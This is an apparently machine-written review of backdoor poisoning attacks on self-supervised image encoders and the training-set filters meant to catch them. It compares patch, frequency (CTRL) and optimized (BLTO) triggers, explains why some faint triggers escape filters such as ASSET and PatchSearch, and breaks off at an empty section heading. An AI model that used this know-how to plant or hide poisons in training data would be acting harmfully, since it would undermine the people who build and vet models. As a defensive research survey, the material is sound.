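# Whether imperceptible poisons evade training-set filters in self-supervised image pretraining

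## Self-supervised pretraining, backdoor poisons and training-set filters

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabeled data. For images, the result is usually an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that similar images get nearby embeddings. Developers train an encoder once on a very large collection of images, a step called pretraining, and then reuse it for many smaller tasks that each need only a few labeled examples.

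Software assembles the collections from the web with little human oversight. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the builders of one encoder, DINOv2, started with about 1.2 billion uncurated web images, dropped near-duplicates, and kept the ones whose embeddings were close to those of images in trusted sets such as ImageNet, to arrive at 142 million training images. Nothing in that procedure checks for tampering, and the embedding of a subtly altered dog photograph will probably still be close to those of trusted dog photographs. Inspecting the images by eye is unrealistic because, as *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) points out, it takes about as much work as labeling them, which self-supervision is meant to avoid.

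In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to a small number of images and leaves them where a scraper will collect them. An encoder trained on these poisons treats ordinary images normally, but it gives an image with the trigger an embedding near those of a target class that the attacker picked in advance. A classifier that relies on the encoder is then likely to mislabel that image. One defense is a training-set filter, which tries to find the poisons and remove them before the final training run. The best-known filters look for a small visible square on the image. Some newer triggers are faint and cover the whole picture, and there is less evidence on how well the filters work against them.

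### How contrastive pretraining works

Most research on these backdoors has used contrastive learning, and the usual reference point is SimCLR. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method. For each image in a batch of N, the program makes two randomly altered copies, called views, by cropping, distorting the colors and blurring. These changes are called augmentations. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the embedding into a shorter vector z. Training adjusts both networks to lower the following loss, and afterwards the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

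$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here i and j are the two views of one image, a "positive pair", and z_i and z_j are their vectors. The index k runs over all 2N views in the batch except i, so it includes j and the 2(N − 1) views of other images, called "negatives". The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. At τ = 0.2, an increase of 0.2 in similarity multiplies a view's weight by about 2.7. The program averages the loss over all positive pairs, in both orders.

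Chen and colleagues had their own name for this formula, but most of the literature calls it InfoNCE, after a loss in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In that paper's interpretation, the fraction is the probability that the model correctly picks which of the other views came from the same image as view i. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images, there are 8,191 candidates. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be guessing at random, with a loss of log 8,191, or about 9.0. The loss falls as the model assigns the true partner a higher probability. The 2018 paper also treated the loss as an estimator of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show that the loss is not a valid estimator,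 and that repairing it gives better estimates but no better performance on later tasks.

It helps to think of backdoors in terms of the multiple-choice reading, in which the network picks the matching view of an image from several candidates. Any feature that helps it match two views lowers the loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues found a harmless example. Two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colors, so a network can match them by color alone and learn little about objects. They added strong color distortion to prevent this. An attacker's trigger gives the network a similar shortcut if it survives the augmentations.

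Some related methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, do not use explicit negatives. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats them together with SimCLR because all of them combine alignment, which pulls views of one image together, with uniformity, which spreads different images apart.

After pretraining, a developer freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for a small labeled set, and trains a simple classifier on them. Researchers also evaluate encoders this way, and *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) describes a linear classifier as the standard protocol. Saha and colleagues trained theirs on 1% or 10% of the labels. Even if the labels are clean, the classifier receives only embeddings, so if the encoder places a ship with a trigger among the trucks, the classifier will label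 it a truck. Retraining the whole encoder on the clean labels helps only partly. When Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues did this to a backdoored encoder in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), wrong assignments to the target class fell from about 1,700 to about 690 out of a possible 4,950. The same model made 18 such errors without the trigger.

### What the attacker controls

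Saha and colleagues set out the threat model that later work has mostly kept. The attacker can release altered images and hope that a scraper picks some of them up, but does not run the training, has no labels to tamper with, and needs no information about the architecture, optimizer or other settings. In their main experiment, they pasted a colored square onto half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This altered about 650 images, or 0.5% of the set. With Rottweiler as the class and BYOL as the pretraining method, the resulting classifier mislabeled 966 test images bearing the square as Rottweiler, compared with 32 for a classifier on a clean encoder. Its accuracy on untouched images was 62.5%, slightly higher than the clean model's 60.0%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

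Because self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, the link between trigger and class has to come from the images themselves, so the attacker usually alters images that really do show the target class. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) accordingly assumes that the attacker holds a small number of target-class images from the same distribution as the training data. The lack of labels also removes one obvious clue for a filter. In supervised learning, an attacker can put a trigger on a picture of a cat and label it "truck", and a filter can look for that mismatch between label and content.

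Why the encoder then associates the trigger with the target class is partly conjecture. Saha and colleagues suggest that a trigger with a rigid appearance looks much the same in both views, so detecting it is an easy way to match them, and because it appears only on target-class images, the encoder comes to treat it as part of that class. Consistent with this, their attack failed when only one of the two views contained the trigger, and it was ineffective on older self-supervised methods that do not compare views. Sun and colleagues argue that the uniformity pressure weakens the association because poisons are different images and are therefore pushed apart. This is how they explain the modest success of fixed patterns, whether a pasted patch or a frequency trigger (a faint periodic pattern over the whole image). They therefore use an optimized trigger, a faint whole-image change produced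 by a network trained to make the backdoor survive pretraining.

Li and colleagues find that when a contrastive backdoor works, the embeddings of the poisons overlap heavily with those of clean target-class images, whereas in supervised attacks the two tend to form separate clusters. They call this overlap entanglement. Filters that look for a separate cluster may therefore miss the poisons.

Another kind of attacker tampers with the encoder directly. *FIDA* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker can pollute only a small part of the training set, from model injection, where the attacker has access to the training process or the weights. BadEncoder, the standard example of model injection, alters an already trained encoder so that triggered inputs produce the embedding the attacker wants. Training-set filters do not help against this attack because the backdoor does not come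 from the victim's data.

### Filters, scanners and test-time detectors

Training-set filters typically work the way Tejankar and colleagues describe for PatchSearch, a filter for visible patches. The defender pretrains an encoder on the suspect data, poisons included, and uses it to give each image, or a well-chosen sample of images, a suspicion score. The defender then removes the images above some cutoff and pretrains again from scratch on the rest. This takes two pretraining runs, and the backdoor should take hold in the first, or the poisons will not stand out. Tejankar and colleagues found the attack too weak to detect with one combination of network and method, so they filtered the data with a more easily attacked encoder and then trained the intended one on the filtered data.

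Filters differ in the data and training they require. PatchSearch uses no trusted data. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) needs a small set of clean images, 1,000 in its tests, but no labels for them. Gupta and Passerone skip the first training run by passing images through an existing general-purpose model and training a conventional classifier to recognize known kinds of tampering. This takes less computation but depends on having examples of the attack.

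Encoder scanners classify a trained encoder as a whole as backdoored or clean. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called DECREE. It searches for the smallest pattern that gives many different images nearly the same embedding when stamped on them. In a backdoored encoder a small pattern is enough, because the trigger already maps stamped images to one dense region. In one of the paper's examples, stamping the real trigger on random images raised their average cosine similarity from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE flags an encoder when the pattern it recovers is smaller than a tenth of the largest possible size.

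DECREE correctly classified 98% to 99% of 444 encoders, 333 of which were backdoored. The test set was favorable to it, though. For the attacks that used an image as their target, Feng and colleagues built the encoders with BadEncoder's code and kept only those where the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. They acknowledge that DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole image, and Sun and colleagues report that it missed their optimized trigger. Even a correct verdict does not identify which images were poisoned, so an owner who learns that an encoder is backdoored and still wants a clean one has to find the poisons or find other data.

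Test-time detectors run later still, when the encoder is in use, and check each incoming image. A recent example, *DEFUSE* (2026), assumes the defender has a suspicious encoder but no knowledge of its training data. It reconstructs an image from the embedding using public generative models and checks whether the reconstruction matches the meaning of the input. If a trigger gives an image of a ship the embedding of a truck, the reconstruction should not match the ship. Because this approach does not use the training set, it covers both data poisoning and direct tampering with the encoder. It leaves the backdoor in place, so the check has to run for as long as the encoder is in use.

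### How to measure a filter

Pan and colleagues split the evaluation into two parts, how well the filter finds poisons and how the model behaves after retraining on the filtered set. The first part uses two rates. The true positive rate (TPR), which some authors call recall, is the share of poisons that the filter flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisons. It depends on the two rates and also on the poisoning rate π, the share of the training set that the attacker altered:

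$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Precision can be low even when the TPR and FPR both look good, because the poisoned fraction π is small. In a training set of 50,000 images with 500 poisons, a filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 450 poisons and 2,475 clean images. Its precision is about 15%, and 50 poisons stay in the training set. For half of the flagged images to be poisons, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.9%. If the set had 50 poisons instead of 500, precision at the original 5% FPR would be below 2%.

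False positives are a bigger problem for a defender who hopes to trace the attacker, because they have to look through six or seven flagged images for each real poison. A defender who only wants a safe encoder can often accept losing some clean images. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean dataset, it discarded about 6,000 images, or 5% of the set, but the final model lost little accuracy.

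The second part of the evaluation uses clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images without the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Some papers exclude test images that already belong to the target class when they compute ASR, and others include them. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, Sun and colleagues report an ASR of about 10% for encoders with no backdoor, which is roughly the share of test images in the target class. Pan and colleagues report 1.8% for a clean SimCLR encoder on the same dataset. An ASR of 10% therefore indicates no attack effect in the first paper but a noticeable remaining effect in the second.

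### Three meanings of "evade"

Papers on these attacks often report that a trigger "evades" detection, but the word covers claims that need different evidence. A trigger is imperceptible when a person looking at the altered image does not notice the change. Poisons escape a filter's ranking when the filter scores them no higher than clean images. The true positive rate (TPR) is then typically no greater than the false positive rate (FPR), since flagging images at random would give equal rates on average. A backdoor survives filtering when the attack success rate (ASR) is still high after the defender removes the flagged images and retrains.

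Imperceptibility is the weakest of these claims, and it may hold only for the training set. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which introduces the frequency-trigger attack CTRL, notes that the attacker can keep the pattern faint in the poisons and make it stronger at test time. The training-set filter and the human inspector therefore see only the faint version.

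Four tests on CIFAR-10 show that the three properties do not always occur together. Spectral signatures, an older filter, looks for poisons along the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

| Filter and trigger | Training | TPR | FPR | Attack before filtering | After filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, faint frequency trigger (Pan and colleagues) | contrastive | 97.4% | 0.69% | ASR 81.4% | ASR 2.5% |
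| Spectral signatures, visible colored square (Pan and colleagues) | contrastive | 0.44% | 7.9% | 435 images misassigned | 478 images misassigned |
| Spectral signatures, visible patch (Pan and colleagues) | supervised | 95.6% | 2.9% | ASR 96.5% | ASR 48.4% |
| ASSET, faint optimized trigger (Sun and colleagues) | contrastive | 5.4% | 32.2% | ASR about 90% | no retraining |

ASSET found nearly all the poisons carrying the imperceptible frequency trigger, and the backdoor disappeared. With the visible colored square, spectral signatures flagged clean images far more often than poisons. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the attack, whose ASR was below 20% before filtering. A backdoor that has barely formed leaves few traces in the embeddings, so a weak attack can evade the filter but poses little threat.

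In the supervised test, the filter performed well by the usual measure, removing all but about 110 of the 2,500 poisons, but those left still produced an ASR of 48%. Three other filters in the same comparison also caught more than 90% of these poisons and left ASRs between 35% and 81%. Pan and colleagues observe that about 30 leftover poisons can sustain an ASR above 30%, but that threshold comes from supervised learning and may not carry over to self-supervised learning. In their contrastive test of the frequency trigger, a filter called Beatrix missed roughly 130 of 500 poisons, yet the ASR dropped from 81% to 17%.

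Sun and colleagues' test of their own optimized trigger is the clearest case of poisons with a faint trigger escaping the ranking. At the rates in that test, the filter would discard about 16,000 clean images and 27 poisons, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to about 1.4%. The team did not retrain on the filtered data, so the backdoor's survival is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

A low attack success rate (ASR) after retraining is not always due to the filter. Sun and colleagues found that adding blur to the augmentations cut the ASR of the CTRL frequency trigger on ImageNet-100 from 36% to 1% without any filter. Measurements of this attack also vary between laboratories. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 1% poisoning, Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 32%, while Pan and colleagues measured 81%. Showing that a filter stopped a backdoor therefore requires a control, in which the same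 training is run on the unfiltered data to confirm that the attack works.

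## How patch, frequency and optimized triggers differ

Most experiments on self-supervised backdoors use the visible patch of Saha and colleagues, the frequency trigger CTRL, or the optimized trigger of Sun and colleagues, BLTO (bi-level trigger optimization). Each leaves different traces for a filter to detect, both in the images and in the encoder trained on them.

### What each trigger adds to an image

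A patch trigger is a small, brightly colored square that the attacker pastes at a random position on images of the target class. The square is the same in every poisoned image, and the rest of the image is unchanged. A filter can therefore search for a small region that recurs across many images and is unrelated to their content.

CTRL changes the whole image slightly. It relies on the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some very fine. The pixel at row i and column j has the value

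$$f(i,j) = \sum_{u}\sum_{v} F(u,v)\, G(i,j,u,v)$$

Here F(u,v) is the strength of the wave with frequencies u and v, and G is the height of that wave at the pixel, a product of two cosines. The attacker raises F for a few chosen frequencies and converts the result back into an image. Every wave runs across the whole image, so raising one F by an amount Δ shifts practically every pixel, but only a little. On a 32×32 image, as in CIFAR-10, the typical shift is Δ/32. CTRL changes only the two color channels, not brightness, because people are less sensitive to changes in color. This adds the same faint periodic pattern to every poison. The pattern is hard to see, but it is concentrated at a few specific frequencies, so a detector that examines the frequency content of images might still find it.

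Some frequency triggers vary from picture to picture. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) sets the strengths of chosen frequencies to a target value instead of raising them by a fixed amount, so the added pattern depends on each picture's original strengths. The attack uses frequencies that survive common smoothing filters, and the paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

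In BLTO, the attacker trains a generator network against a stand-in encoder that imitates the victim's pretraining. The generator takes an image and returns a slightly altered copy, in which no pixel value may move by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The change depends on the image, so there is no fixed square or set of frequencies to match. In an ImageNet-100 example with nautilus as the target class, the difference between the original and altered images shows tentacle-like shapes. Sun and colleagues think this resemblance to real image content helps the trigger survive augmentation.

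A tight limit on each pixel does not make a change invisible. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, scored the triggers by structural similarity, which compares an altered image with its original and equals 1 when they are identical. On CIFAR-10, CTRL and BLTO both scored 0.95 and the patch scored 0.88. On the larger images of ImageNet-100, BLTO scored 0.83, while CTRL and the patch both scored 0.99. The patch scored well there because it was tiny relative to the picture, though it is still a solid block of foreign color. These scores are weak evidence of whether a filter would catch the triggers, since a filter has no original to compare against.

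### Why cropping spoils patches and spares whole-image patterns

For each view, the training program crops a random part of the image and enlarges it to full size. Suppose the crop has half the width and height of the image, and a patch a quarter as wide as the image sits in the center. The crop then contains the whole patch one time in four, and both views contain it one time in sixteen. If the patch sits in a corner, the crop contains all of it only when the crop lines up exactly with that corner. Real crops vary in size, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that many patched images contribute little to the attack.

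Saha and colleagues found that the patch attack fails when only one of an image's two views carries the patch. They tested this with MoCo v2, a contrastive method that stores negatives from earlier batches. In that control, an average of 52 test images were wrongly assigned to the target class, compared with 461 under the ordinary attack and 23 with a clean encoder.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, which introduced CTRL, also tested the effect of patch position. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a patch at random positions reached an ASR of 33.2%. Fixing the patch in the lower-right corner reduced the ASR to 10.5%, which is about chance for ten classes.

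A periodic pattern has no position to miss. Any crop of reasonable size contains several repeats of it, and although enlarging the crop stretches the waves, they remain. CTRL's designers explain the rest with a simplified model, in which the embedding of a poison is a mixture, with weight 1 − α on the embedding c of the clean image and weight α on the embedding t of the trigger. If c′ and t′ are the same two embeddings in the other view, the similarity that training increases is

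$$(1-\alpha)^2\, c\cdot c' + \alpha^2\, t\cdot t' + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(c\cdot t' + t\cdot c')$$

The last term grows when the encoder places the trigger close to the target-class image, which is the association the attacker wants. But the model doesn't fully explain the results. The patch attack failed when only one view had the trigger, even though a term linking trigger and image remains in that case. A likely reason is that the encoder must first learn to recognize the trigger, and the middle term, which rewards this, requires the trigger in both views.

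A pattern that survives cropping may not survive blurring, which averages each pixel with its neighbors and so weakens fine waves. In Sun and colleagues' test on ImageNet-100, blur cut CTRL's ASR from 36% to 1%, while BLTO's went from 98.6% to 99.1%. The comparison favors BLTO because its generator had trained with blur among the simulated augmentations, while CTRL's designers had left blur out of the victim's pipeline. The result still matters in practice, since a victim may well use blur.

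In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness to blur on CIFAR-10. Across four pretraining methods, CTRL's ASR was 11% to 22% with blur and 40% to 81% without it. This may not apply to every frequency trigger, because Yue and colleagues chose their frequencies to withstand this kind of smoothing, but none of the later comparisons includes their trigger.

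### Success rates and the disagreement over CTRL

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 after SimCLR pretraining, except that the range for patches in the last row covers four pretraining methods. All tests used a 1% poisoning rate except those of Chen and colleagues, who report 0.5%. However, their roughly 2,500 poisons would be 5% of the 50,000 training images.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Patch | CTRL | BLTO |
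|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL's designers | about 80% | 33.2% | 85.3% | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | about 90% | 20.8% | 32.2% | 91.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with blur | about 71% | 69.2% | 22.0% | 98.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, no blur | 69% | not tested | 81.1% | not tested |
| Dai and colleagues | about 80% | 13–39% | 97.9% | 90.8% |

Reported attack success rates (ASR) for CTRL range from 22% to 98%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the CTRL paper's to the victim's training code. Their encoders reached about 90% accuracy on clean images, in line with published results for SimCLR, while those in the CTRL paper reached about 80%. They argue that a real victim would prefer the more accurate encoder, so the lower ASR is the realistic one. The result from Dai and colleagues fits this account, since their encoders also had about 80% accuracy and CTRL worked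 even better on them.

Accuracy cannot be the direct cause, though. Chen and colleagues obtained ASRs of both 22% and 81% from encoders with similar, rather low accuracy by switching blur on and off. Sun and colleagues did not use blur in their main test, so something else in their setup weakened CTRL. They did not isolate the cause, but one difference is that they labeled each test image by its nearest neighbors among the embeddings, whereas CTRL's designers trained a small two-layer network as the final classifier. Training length may also play a part, because Chen and colleagues saw CTRL's ASR decline late in pretraining.

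The attacker can also raise the ASR by strengthening the trigger at test time, without changing the poisons. In the CTRL paper, this alone raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 36% to 99%. A high ASR therefore does not imply that the poisons were easy to find or that the attacker made them more conspicuous.

Attack success also depends on the pretraining method. Dai and colleagues measured an ASR of 93% for CTRL with SimSiam, 66% with BYOL and about 10%, or chance, with MoCo v2. BLTO stayed between 91% and 93% on all four methods they tested. In Sun and colleagues' test with the original MoCo, BLTO reached 82%, CTRL 27% and the patch 12%. These last three figures assume that the contents of two of the paper's tables were swapped, which appears to be the case from the numbers in them.

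Results on ImageNet-100 differ even more between studies. Sun and colleagues reported 36% to 47% for CTRL and 96% to nearly 100% for BLTO. Chen and colleagues, who used blur, found at most 5% for CTRL and 32% to 78% for BLTO. Dai and colleagues found that CTRL and the patch were near chance and that BLTO was about ten points below its CIFAR-10 level.

Part of this comes from image size. Dai and colleagues used a patch of the same pixel size on large and small images, so it covered a much smaller share of the large ones. Chen and colleagues enlarged it and measured 34% to 70%. CTRL may have a similar problem. If the transform covers the whole image, the same change Δ to one frequency moves the typical pixel of a 224×224 image one-seventh as much as that of a 32×32 image. The CTRL paper used ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64×64 and reported 20% to 39%.

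### What a weak attack leaves for a filter to find

Dai and colleagues also measured how strongly an encoder responds to each trigger, because they wanted to use the triggers as watermarks to detect when someone has trained on a protected dataset. They computed the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of images from outside the target class, first without the trigger and then with it. The increase measures how much more similar the trigger makes the embeddings of unrelated images.

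For CTRL on CIFAR-10, the increase was 0.31 with SimCLR, where the attack succeeded 98% of the time, and 0.007 with MoCo v2, where it failed. On ImageNet-100, where CTRL also failed, the increase with SimCLR was 0.0001. This evidence is indirect because the increases were measured on triggered test images, while a filter examines the poisoned training images. The results are still consistent with the earlier observation that a filter has little to detect when a backdoor has barely formed.

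A filter that misses the poisons therefore counts as evaded only if the attack works in a control run on unfiltered data, with the same dataset and pretraining method. ASSET's failure on the BLTO poisons meets this condition. A test of CTRL needs its own ASR measurement, because an ASR reported by another laboratory could be off by more than 60 points.

Poisoned data that does not backdoor one encoder can still backdoor another. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could pretrain with MoCo v2 on data containing CTRL poisons, find no backdoor or suspicious images, and pass the data to someone who then gets a backdoored encoder with SimCLR. It is safer to run the filter with the pretraining method most vulnerable to the suspected attack.

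An attack's success also depends on how many poisons remain after filtering. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues counted an average of 1,683 wrong assignments at 1% poisoning, 461 at 0.5%, and a number close to the clean level at 0.05%. A filter that removed half of the patched images at the 1% rate could therefore prevent more than two thirds of the errors. CTRL seems less sensitive to losing poisons. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, its ASR fell from about 85% at 1% poisoning to about 24% at 0.1%, still more than twice the chance level. This comparison is rough because the datasets and methods differ.

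Chen and colleagues added BLTO's trigger to test images and fed them to encoders trained on clean CIFAR-10 data. The classifier still assigned 80% to 90% of the images to the target class. They attribute this to the trigger's resemblance to the target class, which is consistent with the tentacles in the nautilus example. After they corrected for this, poisoning accounted for only 9 to 18 percentage points of BLTO's ASR on CIFAR-10, and 23 to 47 points on ImageNet-100.

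If this is right, even a perfect filter would barely lower the ASR on CIFAR-10, because the trigger works even on encoders trained without poisons. Anyone testing a filter against BLTO would then also need to measure the trigger's effect on a clean encoder and judge the filter by how close the retrained encoder comes to that level.

Some of BLTO's effect seems to come from the trigger alone, but how much is unsettled. Sun and colleagues report a baseline ASR of about 10% for encoders without a backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with 80% to 90% unless they measured it on images without the BLTO trigger or the two teams' generators differ. In Dai and colleagues' tests with SimCLR, the CIFAR-10 trigger raised similarity by 0.13 on the poisoned encoder and by only 0.02 to 0.04 on encoders trained on other, clean datasets. The ImageNet-100 trigger raised it by 0.22 on the poisoned encoder and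 by 0.12 on an encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

### Poisons that ruin the whole encoder

Some imperceptible poisons degrade the encoder for every user instead of planting a backdoor. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) altered every image in CIFAR-10 within the same limit of 8/255. The accuracy of a classifier built on the SimCLR encoder fell from 91.8% to 44.9%, while random noise within the same limit lowered it only to 90.4%. Training-set filters are poorly suited to this attack because the images left after removing a suspicious minority are still poisoned. Unlike most backdoors, however, the attack can be detected with an ordinary accuracy check.

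## Patch filters: their designers' tests and their reliance on a visible patch

A pasted patch covers about 5% of an image, yet in a backdoored encoder it largely determines the image's embedding. Few small regions of an ordinary photograph have that much influence. Tejankar and colleagues built PatchSearch to look for such regions, and a later filter, PoisonCAM, also looks for them but locates them differently. Both work well on visible patches, although the two teams disagree about how reliable PatchSearch is. Neither team tested a trigger that covers the whole image, so for now the best way to predict how the filters would handle one is to work through each of their steps.

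### How PatchSearch finds a patch

A defender can use PatchSearch without knowing the trigger or the target class. The defender pretrains an encoder on the suspect data, then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the images' embeddings into 1,000 clusters. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes, so each class gets about ten clusters on average, and the poisons of one class can end up in their own cluster. The designers expected this because Saha and colleagues had found that patched images lie close together in the embedding space.

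The filter next picks out the region of an image that did most to put it in its cluster. For this it uses Grad-CAM, a method for explaining the output of image classifiers. A self-supervised encoder comes without a classifier, so the designers let the cluster centers stand in for one. Let s be the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the center of its cluster, and let A_k(p) be the strength of the encoder's k-th internal feature at position p, out of P positions. Grad-CAM computes a heatmap H:

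$$H(p) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k(p)}$$

The weight α_k is large when strengthening feature k would bring the image closer to the cluster center. The heatmap therefore has high values wherever the image shows features that place it in its cluster. PatchSearch cuts out the 60×60-pixel window with the highest total value and treats it as a candidate trigger.

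To measure the window's influence, the filter pastes it onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the cluster the window came from. This count is the image's poison score. The test images are the ones closest to their own cluster centers, so they are the hardest to move, and it does no harm if a few of them are poisoned. A real trigger should move a large share of them, while an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear should move few.

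Scoring every image would take a long time, and nearly all of them are clean. PatchSearch therefore scores two random images per cluster, gives each cluster the higher of its two scores, drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters, and repeats until none remain. It scores 2,000 images in the first round, 1,500 in the second, 1,125 in the third, and so on, for a total of about 8,000, or 6% of the training set.

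The designers then use the 20 highest-scoring windows to train a small classifier to find the remaining poisons. Its positive examples are training images with one of these windows resized to between 20 and 80 pixels and pasted at a random place. Its negative examples are unmodified training images. Some of these are poisons with the wrong label, so the designers leave out the 10% of images with the highest poison scores, use strong augmentations and stop training early. They train five such classifiers, average their predictions and remove every image classified as poisoned. The classifier is useful because ranking images by poison score alone sometimes gave low precision, even when the designers scored the whole dataset.

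### What its designers found

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 with ten pairs of target class and patch. They pasted a 50×50 patch at a random position away from the edges, on either half the images of the target class (0.5% of the training set) or all of them (1%). Their main encoder was ViT-B, a large network that processes an image as a sequence of tiles. They pretrained it with the contrastive method MoCo-v3.

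At 0.5% poisoning, 96.5% of the 20 top-ranked images were poisons. The classifier then found 98.8% of all poisons at 48.3% precision, missing about 8 of 650 poisons and removing roughly 900 clean images. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for an encoder trained on clean data. At 1% poisoning, it fell from 51.2% to 1.5%. Results were similar for a ResNet-18, a much smaller convolutional network, pretrained with BYOL. The classifier found 98.0% of poisons at 58.8% precision, and ASR fell from 42.0% to 0.7%.

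With ViT-B, the search took 1.5 hours, compared with about 16 hours for one pretraining run. The designers also suggest training the encoder used for filtering for less time, because the backdoor often reaches much of its final strength well before training ends. This is hard to apply, since a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure how strong the backdoor is. How quickly the backdoor strengthens also varies by target class. In the PoisonCAM team's data, a backdoor aimed at laptops had 92% of its final number of wrong assignments by epoch 60 of 200, while one aimed at geese had 32%.

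PatchSearch depends on the attack having implanted a strong backdoor in the encoder used for filtering. The attack on a ResNet-18 pretrained with MoCo-v2 was too weak for it to detect. The attack success rate (ASR) was 14.2%, and about half of the 20 top-ranked images were clean. When the designers filtered the data with the ViT-B encoder instead, a ResNet-18 trained on the filtered data had an ASR of 0.8%. This workaround needs an encoder that the attack affects strongly, and a defender can only guess which one that is.

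The filter worked on patches of 75×75 and 100×100 pixels, the larger of which covers a fifth of the image, once its designers adjusted the size of the window. They can choose this size without knowing the patch. A badly chosen window gives nearly every image a similar score, so they try several sizes and keep the one whose scores vary most relative to their average. PatchSearch also worked when each poisoned image carried five copies of the patch, which together covered about a quarter of it, and cut the wrong assignments from 1,997 to 42. This is the closest the designers came to testing a trigger spread over an image, but each copy was still a complete, visible patch that fitted inside one window.

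In the filter designers' tests, i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a crop of one training image into another, lowered the attack success rate for ViT-B from 34.5% to 4.9% without removing any images. Using it with the filter lowered the rate to 0.4%.

The designers acknowledge that their defense "assumes that the trigger is patch-based" and smaller than the objects of interest, which may make it less effective against future attacks. In slides for a talk on the work, they justify focusing on patches by calling them "more practical than image-wide perturbations". That judgment was debatable even then, because adding a frequency trigger such as CTRL's requires no training and no more access than pasting a square, although BLTO does require the attacker to train a generator.

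### PoisonCAM replaces the heatmap with masks

Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) introduced PoisonCAM in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* because they found that Grad-CAM often pointed to the wrong place. Their filter keeps the clustering, pasting, gradual pruning and final classifier, but changes how it locates the candidate trigger.

PoisonCAM makes 256 copies of an image and blacks out a random 60×60 window in each. Most copies stay in one cluster. A copy that moves to another cluster gets a score a of 1, since its mask has presumably hidden the trigger. A copy that stays gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on how far its embedding lies from the cluster center compared with the other copies. If d_j is the distance for copy j, and d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances among all the copies, then

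$$a_j = \frac{d_j - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

Each pixel then receives the average score of the masks that covered it, and the window with the highest total becomes the candidate trigger. The distances matter because a mask rarely hides a patch completely. If the masks land uniformly at random, about 60 of the 256 touch a 50×50 patch, but on average fewer than one covers all of it.

Qian and colleagues say the method works because hiding the trigger moves an image from the trigger's target class to its true class. This doesn't quite fit the attack they tested, where the poisons already show the target class, making the two classes the same. The method can still work if patched and ordinary Rottweilers fall into separate clusters, because hiding the patch then moves the image from one Rottweiler cluster to another. Their tests fit this reading, since PoisonCAM located more triggers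 as they raised the number of clusters from 100, until the gain leveled off.

They also found that blacking out the whole window worked better than masking it in a checkerboard pattern or masking a random half of its blocks. This is probably because an encoder can still recognize a patch with pieces missing.

### Two teams, one filter, different results

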